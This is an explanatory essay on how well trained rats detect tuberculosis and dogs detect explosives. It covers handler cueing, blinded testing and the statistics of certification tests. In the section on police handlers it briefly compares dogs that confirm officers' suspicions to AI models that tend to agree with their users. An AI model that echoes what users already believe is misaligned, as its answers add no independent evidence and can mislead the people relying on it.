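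Some of the shared "mistakes" may have been correct. Mahoney and colleagues used GeneXpert, an automated DNA test, to retest 60 samples that six or more rats had marked but that culture or PCR had found negative. It detected tuberculosis in 18 of them, and in 7 of 100 randomly chosen samples that the rats had passed over. Agreement among the rats therefore helped identify some tuberculosis that the laboratory's first tests had missed. The researchers could not afford to retest everything, and they rightly kept these findings out of their main results, because retesting mostly the samples that rats have marked turns false alerts into hits but leaves most of the rats' misses undiscovered.

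APOPO now uses about five rats per sample and counts a single alert as positive. *Tuberculosis diagnostic technology* (Mulder, Mgode and Reid, 2017) gives a hit rate of 72% to 80% for a one-rat threshold, with a false alert rate of 26% to 41%. Because an alert is too unreliable to serve as a diagnosis, technicians spin each marked sample in a centrifuge to concentrate any bacteria and then examine it under a microscope again. APOPO informs the clinic only if they find bacteria, and community volunteers then bring the patient back for treatment. A false alert only takes up some laboratory time, so a lenient threshold makes sense.

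This check is a better version of the test that missed the patient's infection, but it can still fail when a sample contains very few bacteria. If a rat correctly flags a sample that the check misses, the laboratory rejects the alert and does not tell the patient.

### What the rats find

When the results are counted by patient instead of by sample, the average rat in the study by Mahoney and colleagues identified 57 of the 81 people with tuberculosis, and the clinics had identified 47. When at least two of the ten rats had to mark a patient as positive, the group found 66, including at least 19 of the 34 people the clinics had missed. Under the same rule, the group also marked about 35% of the people without the disease.

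These figures may overstate how well the rats did. The colleague beside the cage had the clinic's results at hand. Each rat also sniffed each sample twice, so it could have remembered a clinic-positive sample that had earned it food the first time, and those samples accounted for most of the infections it was supposed to find.

Reither, Jugheli and colleagues ran a stricter test in *Evaluation of Giant African Pouched Rats for Detection of Pulmonary Tuberculosis* (2015). They recruited 469 people in the town of Bagamoyo who had a persistent cough and other symptoms, tested their sputum by microscopy and culture, and followed them for at least five months. Culture confirmed tuberculosis in 109 of them. Another 128 tested negative and recovered without tuberculosis treatment, which is good evidence that they never had it. The main analysis left out everyone whose status was less clear. Seven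 rats sniffed the samples during APOPO's routine sessions, and nobody working with them knew the results.

When two alerts were required, the rats found 57% of the patients with tuberculosis and falsely flagged 20% of those without it. The researchers also computed the area under the curve, which measures performance across all thresholds. It is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the disease drew more alerts than a randomly chosen patient without it, counting ties as half, so guessing scores 0.5. The rats scored 0.72 overall and 0.78 for patients in whom microscopy had also found the disease.

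The 29 patients whom microscopy had missed matter most to a programme of this kind. The rats marked ten of them and scored 0.56 on this group, with a margin of error that includes the score expected from guessing. Reither and colleagues point out that these rats had trained mainly on samples with many bacteria, which fits the experiment on weak samples. The samples had also been moved from their original pots into small vials, and individual rats' hit rates ranged from 31% to 58%. The researchers concluded that the rats did not meet the World Health Organization's requirements for a stand-alone test.

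The results from routine work look much better. Agizew and colleagues report that 69 health facilities sent APOPO samples from 34,565 people in 2023. The facilities found 4,541 cases of tuberculosis themselves. The rats and the laboratory check together raised that total by 48%, finding another 2,176 cases in patients the facilities had sent home as negative. In earlier years the increase was 31% to 44%.

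The 48% gain doesn't measure how well the rats smell. Nobody re-examined the samples they passed over, so the number of cases they missed is unknown. Part of the gain also comes from the second microscope examination, which is more sensitive than the clinics' own. If technicians had concentrated and re-examined every clinic-negative sample, they would have found all 2,176 cases and probably more. The rats made the work manageable by picking out the samples worth examining. To measure how well they picked, APOPO would have to put a random set of the samples they passed over through the same check.

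Another doubt concerns the 1,409 extra cases among patients who had tested negative at facilities that had replaced microscopy with Xpert, a DNA test also known as GeneXpert. Under the microscope, 133 of these patients had moderate or high numbers of bacteria, which is odd because Xpert is more sensitive than microscopy. Agizew and colleagues acknowledge that the rats sniffed a second sample from these patients, not the one Xpert had tested, and that Xpert might have found the second sample positive. Some of the bacteria may also have been harmless lookalikes that take up the same stain. Culture would show whether they were. The researchers recommend culture or a newer DNA test, though mainly because they expect a better check to confirm more of the rats' alerts.

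### Twelve per cent against nine

Most alerts fail the laboratory check, but some of these may still be right. *Use of trained African giant pouched rats as a predictor* (Soka, Mwimanzi and colleagues, 2025) covers 2,401 patients of one hospital who had tested negative for tuberculosis in 2023. The rats marked samples from 1,031 of them, and the laboratory confirmed tuberculosis in 144. Doctors can still diagnose the disease without a positive test, from symptoms, X-rays and medical history, and here they did so without knowing which samples the rats had marked. They diagnosed tuberculosis of the lungs in 12% of the patients whose samples the rats had marked but the laboratory had not confirmed (102 of 846), and in 9% of those whose samples the rats had not marked (117 of 1,304).

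The doctors were blinded, so the rats cannot have influenced them, and the difference suggests that even unconfirmed alerts carry some information. The odds of a diagnosis were 1.39 times as high in the marked group (95% confidence interval 1.05 to 1.84), so the difference is unlikely to be pure chance, though the margin is not large. When the researchers included tuberculosis outside the lungs, the rates were 16% against 13%, and the difference was no longer statistically significant.

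The alerts were nearly useless as a guide to individual patients. The rats had marked 47% of the patients whom doctors later diagnosed with tuberculosis of the lungs, and 39% of those whom they did not diagnose with any form of the disease. More than half of the diagnosed patients had drawn no alert, so a doctor could not take the absence of one as reassurance. These figures are not a fair measure of the rats' overall accuracy, because they leave out the 144 confirmed cases, which were presumably the easiest to smell. The doctors' diagnoses are also unreliable. If some of the patients they treated did not have tuberculosis, the real difference could be larger than the measured one.

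It could also be because rats and doctors both responded to signs of a chest illness other than tuberculosis. In Bagamoyo, the rats were more likely to detect tuberculosis in patients who had a fever. APOPO describes the alerts as a way to decide whom to examine more closely, not as a diagnosis, and the data support no more than that. Soka and colleagues suggest telling doctors about unconfirmed alerts where laboratories are scarce. That might help some patients, but the doctors' diagnoses would then no longer be an independent check on the rats.

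### When targets are rare

The tuberculosis rats encounter many targets, since roughly one in five patients at the clinics has the disease. A dog that searches the same building for explosives every day may never find any, and dogs quickly notice when there is nothing to find. In *The role of context specificity in learning*, Gazit, Goldblatt and Terkel (2005) took seven highly trained explosives dogs along two similar paths, one that always had five hidden explosives and one that had none. Within a few sessions the dogs were searching the empty path much less, though they still searched the other as well as ever.

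The researchers then worked the dogs only on the previously empty path and hid one explosive there every fourth day. The dogs found it less often than they had found explosives before. They did better on a new path where explosives were equally rare, so rarity alone was not the cause. They had learned that the old path was not worth searching, and 12 daily sessions with an explosive hidden there every time did not restore their normal motivation on it.

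Later experiments were more encouraging about recovery. In *Performance decline by search dogs in repetitive tasks, and mitigation strategies* (2015), Porritt, Shapiro and colleagues trained 21 dogs on three explosives and one harmless odour, then had them search a work site for six weeks. One group found nothing, another found explosives, and the third found only the harmless odour. At the end, the researchers planted all four odours at the site. Aviles-Rosa and colleagues recount that half of the dogs in the first group missed the explosives, and that they needed six searches with planted explosives to catch up with the rest. Two refresher days at another location had not prevented this decline.

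The third group did as well on explosives as the dogs that had been finding explosives all along. This is the experiment's most practical result, because some sensitive sites forbid explosive training aids (Angle and Waggoner, 2017, *Vigilance of Detector Dogs in Repetitive Searches*). A handler can keep a dog searching there by planting something safe, but the choice of odour may matter. *Formation of an olfactory search image for explosives odours in sniffer dogs* (2005) reports that dogs found TNT less often after a period in which it had been rare compared with other explosives, but that there was no such effect for C4 or PETN. Some venues do not allow planted targets of any kind.

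Aviles-Rosa and colleagues reproduced the decline in the laboratory. Eighteen dogs learned to find smokeless powder in two nearly identical rooms, where 90% of trials included the powder. The researchers then cut this to 10% in one room. All the dogs did worse in that room but stayed accurate in the other, and they all recovered once the powder was common again. They may have recovered more easily than the dogs on Gazit's path because they went back to finding a target on nine trials out of ten, instead of once a day.

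The dogs mostly failed because they did not search properly, and a person can see that. A dog's accuracy was correlated with how thoroughly it searched, how quickly it started, how it carried its tail and how long it spent on other things in the room. So a handler who cannot smell the powder can still notice when a dog's failure to alert is less reliable than usual. Training rarely prepares handlers or dogs for this. In a survey that Aviles-Rosa and colleagues cite, most handlers included at most one blank search in a training session.

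### How many seeds, and what to do without them

Seeded samples work for the rats partly because they appear in the same cage and row as the samples being screened, so there is no separate place where searching goes unrewarded. But there must be enough of them. Edwards, Ellis and colleagues (2017), in *Tuberculosis detection by pouched rats*, gave eight rats sets in which only about 5% of samples were positive, and varied the share of samples that could earn food between 10% and 2%. The rats remained accurate down to 4% and did clearly worse at 2%, so a session of 70 samples needs at least three known positives.

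Known positives have to come from another test, and the animal must not be able to tell them from the other samples except by the disease. In 2023, APOPO's rats alerted to 98.7% of the Xpert-positive samples that staff used for rewards. That may show how well rats do when the labels are good. But if those samples also differed from the others in age, storage or handling, the rats may have been responding to that instead.

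Where no other test exists, the simplest substitute is to reward the animal whether or not it was right. DeChant, Aviles Rosa and colleagues (2023), in *A laboratory model of canine search vigilance decrement, II*, tried this with the same 18 dogs in the room where targets were rare. Nine of them got food after about two-thirds of trials, whatever they had done. These dogs responded somewhat more than the other nine, but the difference was not statistically significant. They also tended to give more false alerts. The researchers had expected this problem, and after the first three dogs they began waiting five seconds after each trial before giving the food, so that the dogs would be less likely to connect it with an alert. The experiment is fairly weak evidence that such rewards teach false alerts, but it gives handlers little reason to use them.

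*Evaluation of the Efficacy of a Rat Agreement Based Reinforcement Procedure* (LaLonde, 2013) tested a substitute that does depend on what the animal smells. Two rats sniffed the samples without any reward. Two others then sniffed the same samples and got food only for alerts at samples that both of the first two had marked. Hit rates and false alert rates were nearly the same as under the usual procedure. A test with only four rats shows that the method can work for a while, but not that it is safe to rely on. The first two rats get no food, so they would presumably stop alerting in time unless rats took turns in that role or earned food in other sessions. Rewarding agreement also rewards any mistake that the rats share, and the ten rats in the study by Mahoney and colleagues shared many.

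## Keeping the handler's expectations out of the result

A dog's handler has far more influence over the result than the person beside the cage of a rat trained to smell tuberculosis. The handler decides where the dog searches and when to move on, often holds its lead, and says whether it has found anything. If the handler suspects one suitcase in a row, that suspicion can affect each of these steps.

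### Cueing and misreading

Cueing changes what the dog does, whereas misreading changes only what the handler reports.

Dogs can learn to follow their handlers' cues during training that seems to be going well. The UK's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) describes how this happens. A dog approaches a hidden sample, and the handler, who knows where it is, gets a tennis ball ready to throw. The dog notices and freezes, which is its trained alert, and the handler throws the ball. With repetition, the dog learns to freeze as soon as it sees or hears the handler reach for the ball. The problem doesn't show in the training record, because all of the dog's rewards were for alerts near real samples.

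Reaching for the ball is one such cue. *Cueing and Probable Cause* (Ensminger and Papet, 2011), a legal article on drug dogs, lists others that Papet noticed while training and testing security teams. Handlers changed the pitch of their voices, tightened the lead, tapped surfaces, circled back to places the dog had already sniffed, or stood still near a possible hiding place. Some of these actions are also reasonable ways to run a search. A handler who returns to a spot that the dog hurried past may be correcting a careless search, but if the handler does this mainly in suspicious places, the dog can learn that going back signals suspicion.

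Handlers are most likely to misread a dog when they rely on something less definite than its trained alert. Ensminger and Papet describe a traffic stop in Nebraska where a trooper said that his dog, Robbie, had alerted by sniffing more intensely around parts of a car. Robbie was trained to signal by scratching, and he had not scratched. The trooper acknowledged that the change was subtle and that perhaps only someone who knew the dog would recognise it. Defence experts thought that the trooper could have caused the behaviour by stopping, blocking the dog's way or switching the lead between hands. They saw nothing on the video to suggest that Robbie had smelled drugs. In 2000 a federal court rejected the alert because other people could not observe any sign of it.

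If the only record is that the handler called an alert, nobody can tell whether the handler cued the dog, misread it, correctly reported the dog's own mistake, or made the alert up. In another case that Ensminger and Papet cite, police told a suspect that a dog had alerted to her luggage when no dog had sniffed it.

A dog that follows its handler's cues needs double-blind training, but such training will not help a handler who misreads a dog that was right. Video can sometimes show which problem a team has. In one experiment, two dogs following scent trails alerted to the wrong person, and the researchers concluded from the recordings that the handlers had cued the dogs. Ensminger and Papet point out that this happened even though the handlers knew they were being filmed.

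### Eighteen teams and no targets

In *Handler beliefs affect scent detection dog outcomes* (2011), Lisa Lit, Julie Schweitzer and Anita Oberbauer tested what happens when handlers wrongly believe they know where a target is. They recruited 18 certified teams from law-enforcement agencies. Thirteen of the dogs searched for drugs, three for explosives and two for both, according to AviationPros' *Inside Airport Security Blog*.

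The teams worked in a church that neither the dogs nor the handlers had visited before. Each team searched each of four rooms twice, for five minutes at a time. According to their university, the researchers told the handlers that each room might contain up to three targets, and that a piece of red paper would mark a target's location in two of the rooms (UC Davis, 2011).

In fact there were no drugs or explosives to find. One room had no paper and no decoys, the second had a paper marker, the third had hidden decoys (sausage and tennis balls) to attract the dogs' interest, and the fourth had decoys with a paper marker at the same spot. To maintain the deception, an experimenter carried a box of marijuana and a bag of gunpowder into each room at the start of each day and briefly set them down by the door. An observer who did not know how the room was set up recorded where the handlers called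 alerts.

Every alert was therefore false. *False Alerts* (Erowid, 2011), an article critical of drug dogs, reports that handlers called 225 alerts in 144 searches, and only 21 searches had none. One team apparently called no alerts in its eight searches, so the other 17 teams completed only 13 of their 136 searches without a false alert.

The average number of alerts was about the same in all four rooms, but the paper changed where handlers called them. In the rooms with paper, handlers called more alerts at the marked spot than elsewhere. They also called more at the marked spots than at the unmarked sausage and tennis balls. Searches with no alerts were more common in the rooms without paper.

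If the dogs' interest in other smells had been the main cause of these false alerts, the sausage should have attracted more alerts than the red paper. Red paper means nothing to a drug dog, so it probably led to alerts through its effect on the handlers.

The total of 225 false alerts is harder to interpret, because the handlers expected targets in every room, including the one with no paper and no decoys. The experiment did not measure how often these teams give false alerts in ordinary work, and that rate could be much lower.

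### What survives the objections

Many handlers and trainers were furious about the deception. Lit told NPR that the study was "a real career-ender", and she could not get handlers to cooperate with further research. Their anger is understandable, but it isn't evidence against the result. A better objection is that handlers rarely get such definite information from someone they trust. Ensminger and Papet compare the experiment to a search in which the police have watched a suspect drive off with a pound of marijuana and then get out of the car without it. At an ordinary traffic stop the handler has only a hunch, so the effect may be weaker.

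Hunches can still be strong, however. A police dog handler in Walla Walla, Washington, told NPR that officers mainly use the dogs to confirm what they already suspect, and that the dogs alert about 99% of the time. If so, the alerts add very little to the officers' suspicions, even if the suspicions are usually right. (AI models that tend to agree with their users raise a similar problem.)

Ensminger and Papet also suspect contamination. The bag held about 170 grams of gunpowder, whereas many trainers use between one and ten grams, and its smell could have lingered in the rooms. The study had no comparison room that the drugs and gunpowder had never entered. The researchers replied that no dog had alerted near the door where the containers had stood. Lingering odour may still explain some of the 225 alerts, but it does not readily explain why they clustered at the paper markers. If an experimenter's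 hands had carried traces to the markers, they should also have carried them to the sausage and tennis balls.

The lack of video is a more serious weakness. The dogs may have given their trained alert at the paper because the handlers lingered there. The handlers may instead have called alerts that the dogs never gave, or brought the dogs back to the marked spots more often, which would give the dogs more chances to make a mistake. Lit herself said someone should repeat the experiment with cameras.

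A 2012 study concluded the opposite, that police dogs found their targets whatever their handlers believed. False alerts seemed to increase with the handlers' beliefs, but the increase was not statistically significant. These results do not conflict much with the church experiment, because it had no targets for the dogs to find.

The experiment is still good evidence that handlers report more alerts where they believe there is a target. It does not show how much of the increase comes from handlers cueing the animal and how much from misreading it, or how large the effect is on a normal working day.

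### Telling handlers how many targets there are

Nine years later, Mallory DeChant, Cameron Ford and Nathaniel Hall studied how handlers' knowledge affects their dogs' searches, without deceiving anyone. *Effect of Handler Knowledge of the Detection Task on Canine Search Behavior* describes their experiment with 20 professional teams and 39 sport teams. The professional dogs searched for explosives, drugs, bed bugs or traces of arson, and the sport dogs for birch oil, which handlers use in competitions.

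Each team searched three areas, most about the size of a classroom. The first two each contained one target, and the third contained only plastic gloves, as a distractor. About half the handlers in each category were told beforehand that there were exactly two targets and that one area had no target. The others were told only that they would search three areas. When a handler called an alert, the experimenter immediately said whether it was correct, but nobody told the handlers about targets they had missed.

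In the empty third area, searches lasted 69 seconds longer for sport handlers who did not know the number of targets than for those who did. The dogs of handlers who did not know also looked back at them about three times as often. Dogs often look to a person when they cannot solve a problem, such as getting food out of a closed box, and a search with nothing to find may be similar. The professional teams showed no clear difference in either measure, and only six of the 20 professional dogs looked back at all in the third area.

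In the empty area, 51% of the sport teams and 40% of the professional teams called at least one false alert. Within each category, handlers who knew the number of targets did not differ detectably from those who did not.

This result is compatible with the church experiment. The paper markers in 2011 had mainly affected where false alerts occurred, and neither group in 2020 had any reason to expect a target at a particular spot. The information given to handlers did not clearly change the total number of false alerts in either experiment.

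Telling handlers the number of targets also did little to change their expectations. In a survey afterwards, informed and uninformed handlers reported about the same expectation of a target in the third area. Missed targets may be part of the reason, since the professional teams missed 17 of their 40 targets and the sport teams missed 27 of their 78. An informed handler who had found only one target would enter the empty third area expecting another. Only eight of the informed sport handlers had found both targets and could infer that none were left. Two of those eight still called an alert there. They may have lost count, suspected a trick, or simply reported what their dogs did.

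The professional sample was too small to rule out a large effect. Eight of the 20 professional teams gave a false alert in the empty area. If six of those teams had been in one group of ten and two in the other, the difference would not have been statistically significant, so the experiment could have missed a threefold effect of handlers' knowledge on the false alert rate. The sport comparison is more precise, but its margin of error is still about 30 percentage points in either direction.

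To compare single-blind and double-blind searches, the researchers had 14 of the professional teams and all the sport teams search two more areas the same day, with one target in each. DeChant, who knew where the targets were, watched one search and faced the wall during the other. The teams' accuracy did not differ detectably between the two. This suggests that a judge who knows the answer can avoid giving it away, but DeChant was a trained researcher who knew about cueing, and even Pfungst had trouble suppressing his own signals to Clever Hans. A judge who knows less about cueing, or who wants the team to pass, might do worse. The search with DeChant facing the wall was also not fully double-blind in NIST's sense, because someone in the room still knew the answer.

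### Changing the handler

Researchers can also study the handler's influence by giving the dog a different handler. For *You Are Not My Handler!* (2018), Jamieson, Baxter and Murray trained nine dogs for three months to find Bengal tiger droppings. They then tested each dog with its trainer and with another woman of similar build and experience. The second woman had about half an hour's practice and information about each dog, but the dogs first met her when testing began. With each handler, a dog searched rows of bricks containing 16 targets in total, and neither handler knew where the targets were.

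The dogs had a significantly lower hit rate with the unfamiliar handler, and three of the nine found nothing with her. The dogs were also more distracted with her, and the more time a dog spent distracted, the fewer targets it found. The three dogs that found nothing still correctly ignored 98% to 100% of the non-target samples, because they hardly alerted to anything. If the researchers had reported only false alerts, these dogs would have seemed excellent.

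Cueing is an unlikely explanation for the difference, because the trainer did not know where the targets were either. Misreading is also unlikely, because an observer recorded the dogs' alerts. The dogs apparently worked less willingly for someone they did not know. However, the dogs were not working professionals, and the experiment used only one unfamiliar handler, so the problem could have been specific to her.

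Handlers expect a change of handler to affect a dog's work. In *Insights from the field*, one handler says that a gun fires the same way for anyone, but that his dog would work for another handler without giving its full effort. According to Jamieson and colleagues, the Belgian army considers a dog team fully operational two weeks after a change of handler, but nobody knows how long the adjustment takes.

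Swapping handlers is therefore a poor test for cueing on its own. A dog that does worse with a new handler may be missing the old handler's cues, or it may just be unsettled. A double-blind test with the usual handler is more informative, because it removes any cues the handler could give about the target's location but keeps the dog with someone it knows.

### Reading the dog beyond its alert

Dogs often react to a target without giving the trained alert. DeChant, Ford and Hall used their videos of missed targets to compare how long each dog sniffed at the hiding place and at a similar spot three metres away on its path. Professional dogs sniffed at the missed target for about 9.5 seconds longer on average, and sport dogs for about 3 seconds longer. Many of the dogs had probably noticed something but had not shown it clearly enough for the handler to call an alert.

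In *Using Sniffing Behavior to Differentiate True Negative from False Negative Responses*, Concha, Mills and colleagues (2014) measured sniffing under tighter control. Ten dogs searched a carousel with eight arms, one of which held the chemical amyl acetate. The handler did not know which arm held it and stood behind a screen with a one-way mirror. The researchers took 20 video clips of each dog, five for each possible outcome, and timed the sniffs frame by frame.

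| Outcome | Average first sniff | Average second sniff, if any |
|---|---|---|
| Hit | 0.50 seconds | 0.26 seconds |
| False alert | 0.47 seconds | 0.29 seconds |
| Miss | 0.41 seconds | 0.22 seconds |
| Correctly passed over | 0.27 seconds | No dog sniffed twice |

Dogs sniffed once and briefly when they correctly passed over an empty arm, but tended to sniff for longer, and often sniffed again, when they missed a target. This could help someone decide how far to trust a dog that doesn't alert. It is much less useful for checking an alert, because dogs sniffed for about as long before a false alert as before a hit.

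Handlers would also struggle to use these differences in the field. The first sniff at a missed target lasted about a seventh of a second longer, or three to four frames of video. A second sniff is easier to see, but the clips make it look more informative than it would be in practice. The researchers chose equal numbers of misses and correct passes, whereas a real search has far more empty places than missed targets. None of the 50 clips of correct passes showed a second sniff, but the true rate could be as high as about 6%. At that rate, a dog that checked 1,000 empty places would sniff twice at about 60 of them.

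A neutral observer can treat every long or repeated sniff alike, for example by sending a second dog to that spot. A handler with a suspicion is likely to notice a long sniff at the suspected car and ignore the same behaviour at the next one. The handler may also stop to watch more closely, and stopping is itself a cue. DeChant, Ford and Hall warn that the extra sniffing they measured might have led to false alerts if the handlers had strongly believed that a target was there. This may partly explain what happened at the red paper in the church.

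One sensible precaution is to record a dog's interest, such as a long sniff, separately from an alert. NPSA's *Canine detection guidance notes* distinguish "interest" from hits, misses and false alarms. The people in charge can then see that a place may deserve another look.

### Sensors and software

A harness with motion sensors or a program that analyses video could automatically measure a dog's pauses and sniffs, including those too short for people to judge, and the officer's suspicions about a suitcase would not affect how it measured them. Concha and colleagues wrote in 2014 that they were working on technology to assess sniffing in real time during field searches. Their published results show that sniffing behaviour contains useful information, but people measured it afterwards from recordings made by cameras mounted close to each sample. Measuring a dog as it moves around a cluttered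 room is much harder.

Even a very accurate sensor would not detect cueing if it measured only the dog. If a handler's pause makes the dog linger, the sensor will correctly record that it lingered. The system would also have to track the handler to establish who changed behaviour first.

If developers train the software on recordings labeled with handlers' calls, it may learn to repeat the handlers' mistakes, much as APOPO's rats could learn from a technician's false positives. Searches with planted targets and blanks would provide better labels. The developers would then need to test the program in double-blind searches with new dogs and handlers, to see whether it finds targets the handlers miss without adding too many false alerts.

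Army Technology describes a simpler device that doesn't interpret the dog's behaviour. This training system, from the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, uses hidden radio tags and a detector, so the handler can train without knowing where the target is. It can also track the dog's route through the search area and display it as a timeline. That would help show whether a dog that missed a target never went near it or passed it without alerting.

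### How to run the search

In training, handlers often know where the target is. Lauryn DeGreeff, a researcher at Florida International University, raises this problem in FIU News' *New study reveals gaps in bomb sniffing dog training resources* and recommends double-blind training, in which someone else hides the target and then leaves. NPSA advises that person to touch other parts of the area too, so that the dog can't follow their scent to the hiding place.

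Blinded handlers will still guess, so the hiding places should be random. Fred Helfers, a retired police dog handler who designs certification tests in the Pacific Northwest, rolls dice to decide which cars or suitcases will contain drugs. The handlers' guesses are then no better than chance, and a dog that follows those guesses will do badly. In real police work, the guesses may be quite good, so a dog that follows them could find a lot of drugs, but its alerts would not be independent evidence.

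Officers in the field can also sometimes keep a handler from knowing what they suspect. Ensminger and Papet describe a Michigan case in which a handler took her dog around both the suspect's car and a test car. The dog alerted only at the suspect's car, and the court thought this made cueing less likely. But the handler knew which car was which, so she could have cued the dog only at the suspect's car. The comparison would have been much stronger if a colleague had asked her to search both cars without telling her which one the police suspected.

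Some searches should contain no target, and occasionally several in a row should be blank. Helfers told NPR that some new teams failed when the dice produced a run of blank searches. He thinks the handlers could not believe there were no drugs, kept their dogs working around the car and perhaps saw something that wasn't there. In the 2020 experiment, sport teams made false alerts about 20 seconds later in a search than correct ones, which fits his account. However, DeChant, Ford and Hall found no sign that handlers who reported more blank or double-blind training did better. This is weak evidence against such training, because the sample was small and the handlers described their own habits, but the benefits still need a proper trial.

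Handlers should also say aloud where the dog has alerted, or that the area is clear, before they get any feedback, and someone should write it down. Otherwise it is too easy to decide afterwards that a wrong alert was only interest, or that interest at the right spot was an alert. NPSA suggests giving the handler the target's location on a folded piece of paper to open only after the dog has indicated. The handler can then reward a correct alert at once, even though nobody present knew the location during the search. The handler should get a folded paper for blank searches too, or its absence will reveal that there is no target.

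Finally, a camera on a tripod should record both the handler and the dog. A person holding the camera could also cue the dog if they knew where the target was. Someone who does not know the target's location can then watch the recording and note who changed behaviour first, much as Pfungst's observers did with stopwatches. If the handler stopped before the dog showed any interest, the handler may have cued it. If the dog reacted first, the handler was probably following the dog. If the handler called an alert but the recording shows no sign of one, the handler probably misread the dog.

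## Testing a team before it works

Someone who hires a dog team cannot tell from a few blind searches whether it is good, because the dog may have been lucky or the hiding places easy. Most organisations therefore make teams pass a certification test before they start work and again every year. An assessor hides some targets, the team searches for them, and the assessor compares the team's hits, misses and false alerts with a pass mark.

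### What a test contains

The AAFS Standards Board's *Standard for Training and Certification of Canine Detection of Explosives* (ANSI/ASB Standard 092, 2021) is a US national standard that describes such a test for explosives dogs. Every team must search luggage or parcels, rooms, and vehicles, and complete at least one further exercise, such as an odour line-up or a search of an aircraft, a ship or an open field. The assessor must include six kinds of explosive in the test: TNT, ammonium nitrate, black powder, double-base smokeless powder, PETN and RDX, which is the explosive in C4. Most of the samples weigh at least a quarter of a pound (about 110 grams). The assessor hides them at least half an hour before the first search so that the odour has time to spread.

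A parcel search has at least ten parcels, of which at least two contain explosives and at least one contains a distractor. A room search covers at least three rooms. Each room has at most one target, and at least one room has none. A vehicle search has at least ten vehicles and at most one target for every five. The assessor tells the handler the limits of the search but not how many targets there are.

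The odour line-up tests whether the dog recognises the explosives when they are easy to smell. In the basic version, the assessor sets out at least 18 identical containers about a metre apart. Six hold different explosives, and at least six others hold distractors such as crayons, soap or dog food. The team may search each container twice and must find all six explosives. A dog that passes the line-up but misses the same explosives in a room presumably has trouble searching. According to the standard, passing the line-up does not show that a team is ready for real work.

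To earn the certificate, a team needs a hit rate of at least 90% and a false alert rate of no more than 10%. Without a limit on false alerts, a dog that alerted at everything would pass.

Other rules are meant to stop teams from passing for the wrong reasons. The assessor must not routinely train the team, and the explosives should not be samples the dog has trained on. Where possible, a dog that is not taking part walks through the area beforehand, so that the first team is neither helped nor hindered by searching a place no dog has visited. Double-blind testing is recommended for at least one part of the test, but a team can earn the certificate in single-blind searches alone.

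### Other schemes

Some schemes require less. Oklahoma's pass mark for explosives dogs is 70%, although its assessors can use as little as five grams of explosive, which may be harder to find. The United States Police Canine Association (USPCA) requires a team to find five of six hidden explosives and pass an odour test. Its assessors fully open any airtight package before hiding it.

A high pass mark doesn't necessarily make a test hard, because handlers may be able to guess some of the answers. The North American Police Work Dog Association's *Certification Rules* (2021) require a team to search for 12 explosive samples with no more than one error, including false alerts. The rules also state that each area contains three samples and that exactly one of the four rooms is blank. A handler who has read them and has called alerts in three rooms can therefore guess that the fourth is empty.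 Assessors try to discourage counting by telling handlers that they can't return to a room they have left, but handlers still know that only one room is blank.

The agency being tested also supplies the explosives, so a dog may search for the same samples it trains with. It could then pass the test by remembering them, as the prostate cancer dogs appear to have remembered individual donors.

The private security version of the UK government's *National Canine Training and Accreditation Scheme* (2021) has stronger safeguards against such shortcuts. Police or government instructors assess the teams, and a police force cannot carry out the first assessment of a team it trained. Software generates a different odour line-up for each team. The team then completes four ordinary searches, at least three in places that people use regularly. In each search, the assessor puts out at least two distractors.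 The assessor also touches or disturbs at least six other places without leaving anything there, which exposes a dog that follows traces of the person who hid the sample.

A team fails if it gives three or more false alerts in the ordinary searches. The public version of the scheme omits sensitive details and includes no limit on misses, so outsiders cannot compare the scheme's pass mark with the American ones. A team that fails an annual test loses its licence immediately and has one chance to pass within 60 days.

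### What ten targets can show

Even a well-designed test is a small sample of a team's work. Suppose a team has a true hit rate of 90%, so that it would find nine in ten of a very large number of similar targets. With ten targets and nine hits needed, it passes if it finds all ten or misses exactly one:

chance of passing = 0.9¹⁰ + 10 × 0.9⁹ × 0.1 ≈ 0.74

So about a quarter of such teams fail, although they are exactly as good as the pass mark requires. A team with a true hit rate of 70% passes about 15% of the time. The table gives the same calculation for other teams and pass marks. The calculation treats each target as independent and ignores false alerts and odour line-ups.

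| True hit rate | 9 of 10 needed | 11 of 12 needed (NAPWDA) | 5 of 6 needed (USPCA) | 7 of 10 needed (a 70% mark) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 91% | 88% | 97% | over 99% |
| 90% | 74% | 66% | 89% | 99% |
| 80% | 38% | 27% | 66% | 88% |
| 70% | 15% | 9% | 42% | 65% |

Retests give weak teams a better chance of passing than the table shows. If the team with a 70% hit rate takes the ten-target test three times without improving, it has a 38% chance of passing at least once. This is a good reason to require more training after a failure, as Standard 092 does, and to keep a record of failed attempts.

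A perfect score is also weak evidence when the test has few targets. A team that misses a quarter of all targets will still find ten out of ten about 6% of the time. To be 95% confident that a team misses fewer than one target in ten, an assessor needs to see it find 29 out of 29, because a team with a 10% miss rate would do that less than 5% of the time (0.9²⁹ is about 0.047). For a miss rate below 1%, the same level of confidence requires 299 targets without a miss.

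Standard 092 makes this problem worse if assessors apply the 90% mark to each search separately, as its wording suggests. A parcel search may have only two targets, so a team that misses one fails. A team with a true hit rate of 90% finds both only 81% of the time.

The independence assumption also fails if a dog has never learned to recognise one explosive, such as TNT, because it will miss that explosive every time. If one of ten targets is TNT, the dog can still score nine out of ten and pass. NAPWDA's test has 12 samples and normally seven required explosives, so at least two of the explosives appear only once, and a team may miss one sample. The basic line-up in Standard 092 avoids this problem by requiring the dog to find all six explosives, but a team can choose another exercise instead.

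The obvious solution is to count more targets, which can be spread over several tests. Standard 092 requires at least 16 hours of training a month and records of the results. A team that searches for four blind targets a week would have 29 results in about two months. These would be good evidence if someone other than the handler chose the hiding places and wrote down the calls, although a dog's performance may change over that time.

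### Fifty-six working teams

Until recently, nobody had checked whether teams that passed Standard 092 also did well in realistic searches. For *Explosive detection canines in the field*, Karpinsky, Browning and colleagues (2025) recruited 56 working teams from law enforcement, government and private companies. They tested 20 in an office building in the southwestern United States, 17 at a university in the southeast and 19 in a prison in the west. Each trial lasted two days and combined the standard's searches with more realistic ones, such as searches of a pile of boxes, a large outdoor area and people carrying luggage.

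None of the 54 teams that completed at least one full day reached the pass mark. The best team found 88% of the targets and had a false alert rate of 6%. Eight teams found 70% or more of the targets, but three of those had false alert rates above 10%. Thirty-six teams found half of the targets or fewer.

Chance could explain the best team's failure, but not 54 failures without a single pass, let alone 36 teams finding half the targets or fewer. The planned line-ups and standard searches contained 22 targets over the two days, and a team with a true hit rate of 90% would fall below the pass mark about 38% of the time.

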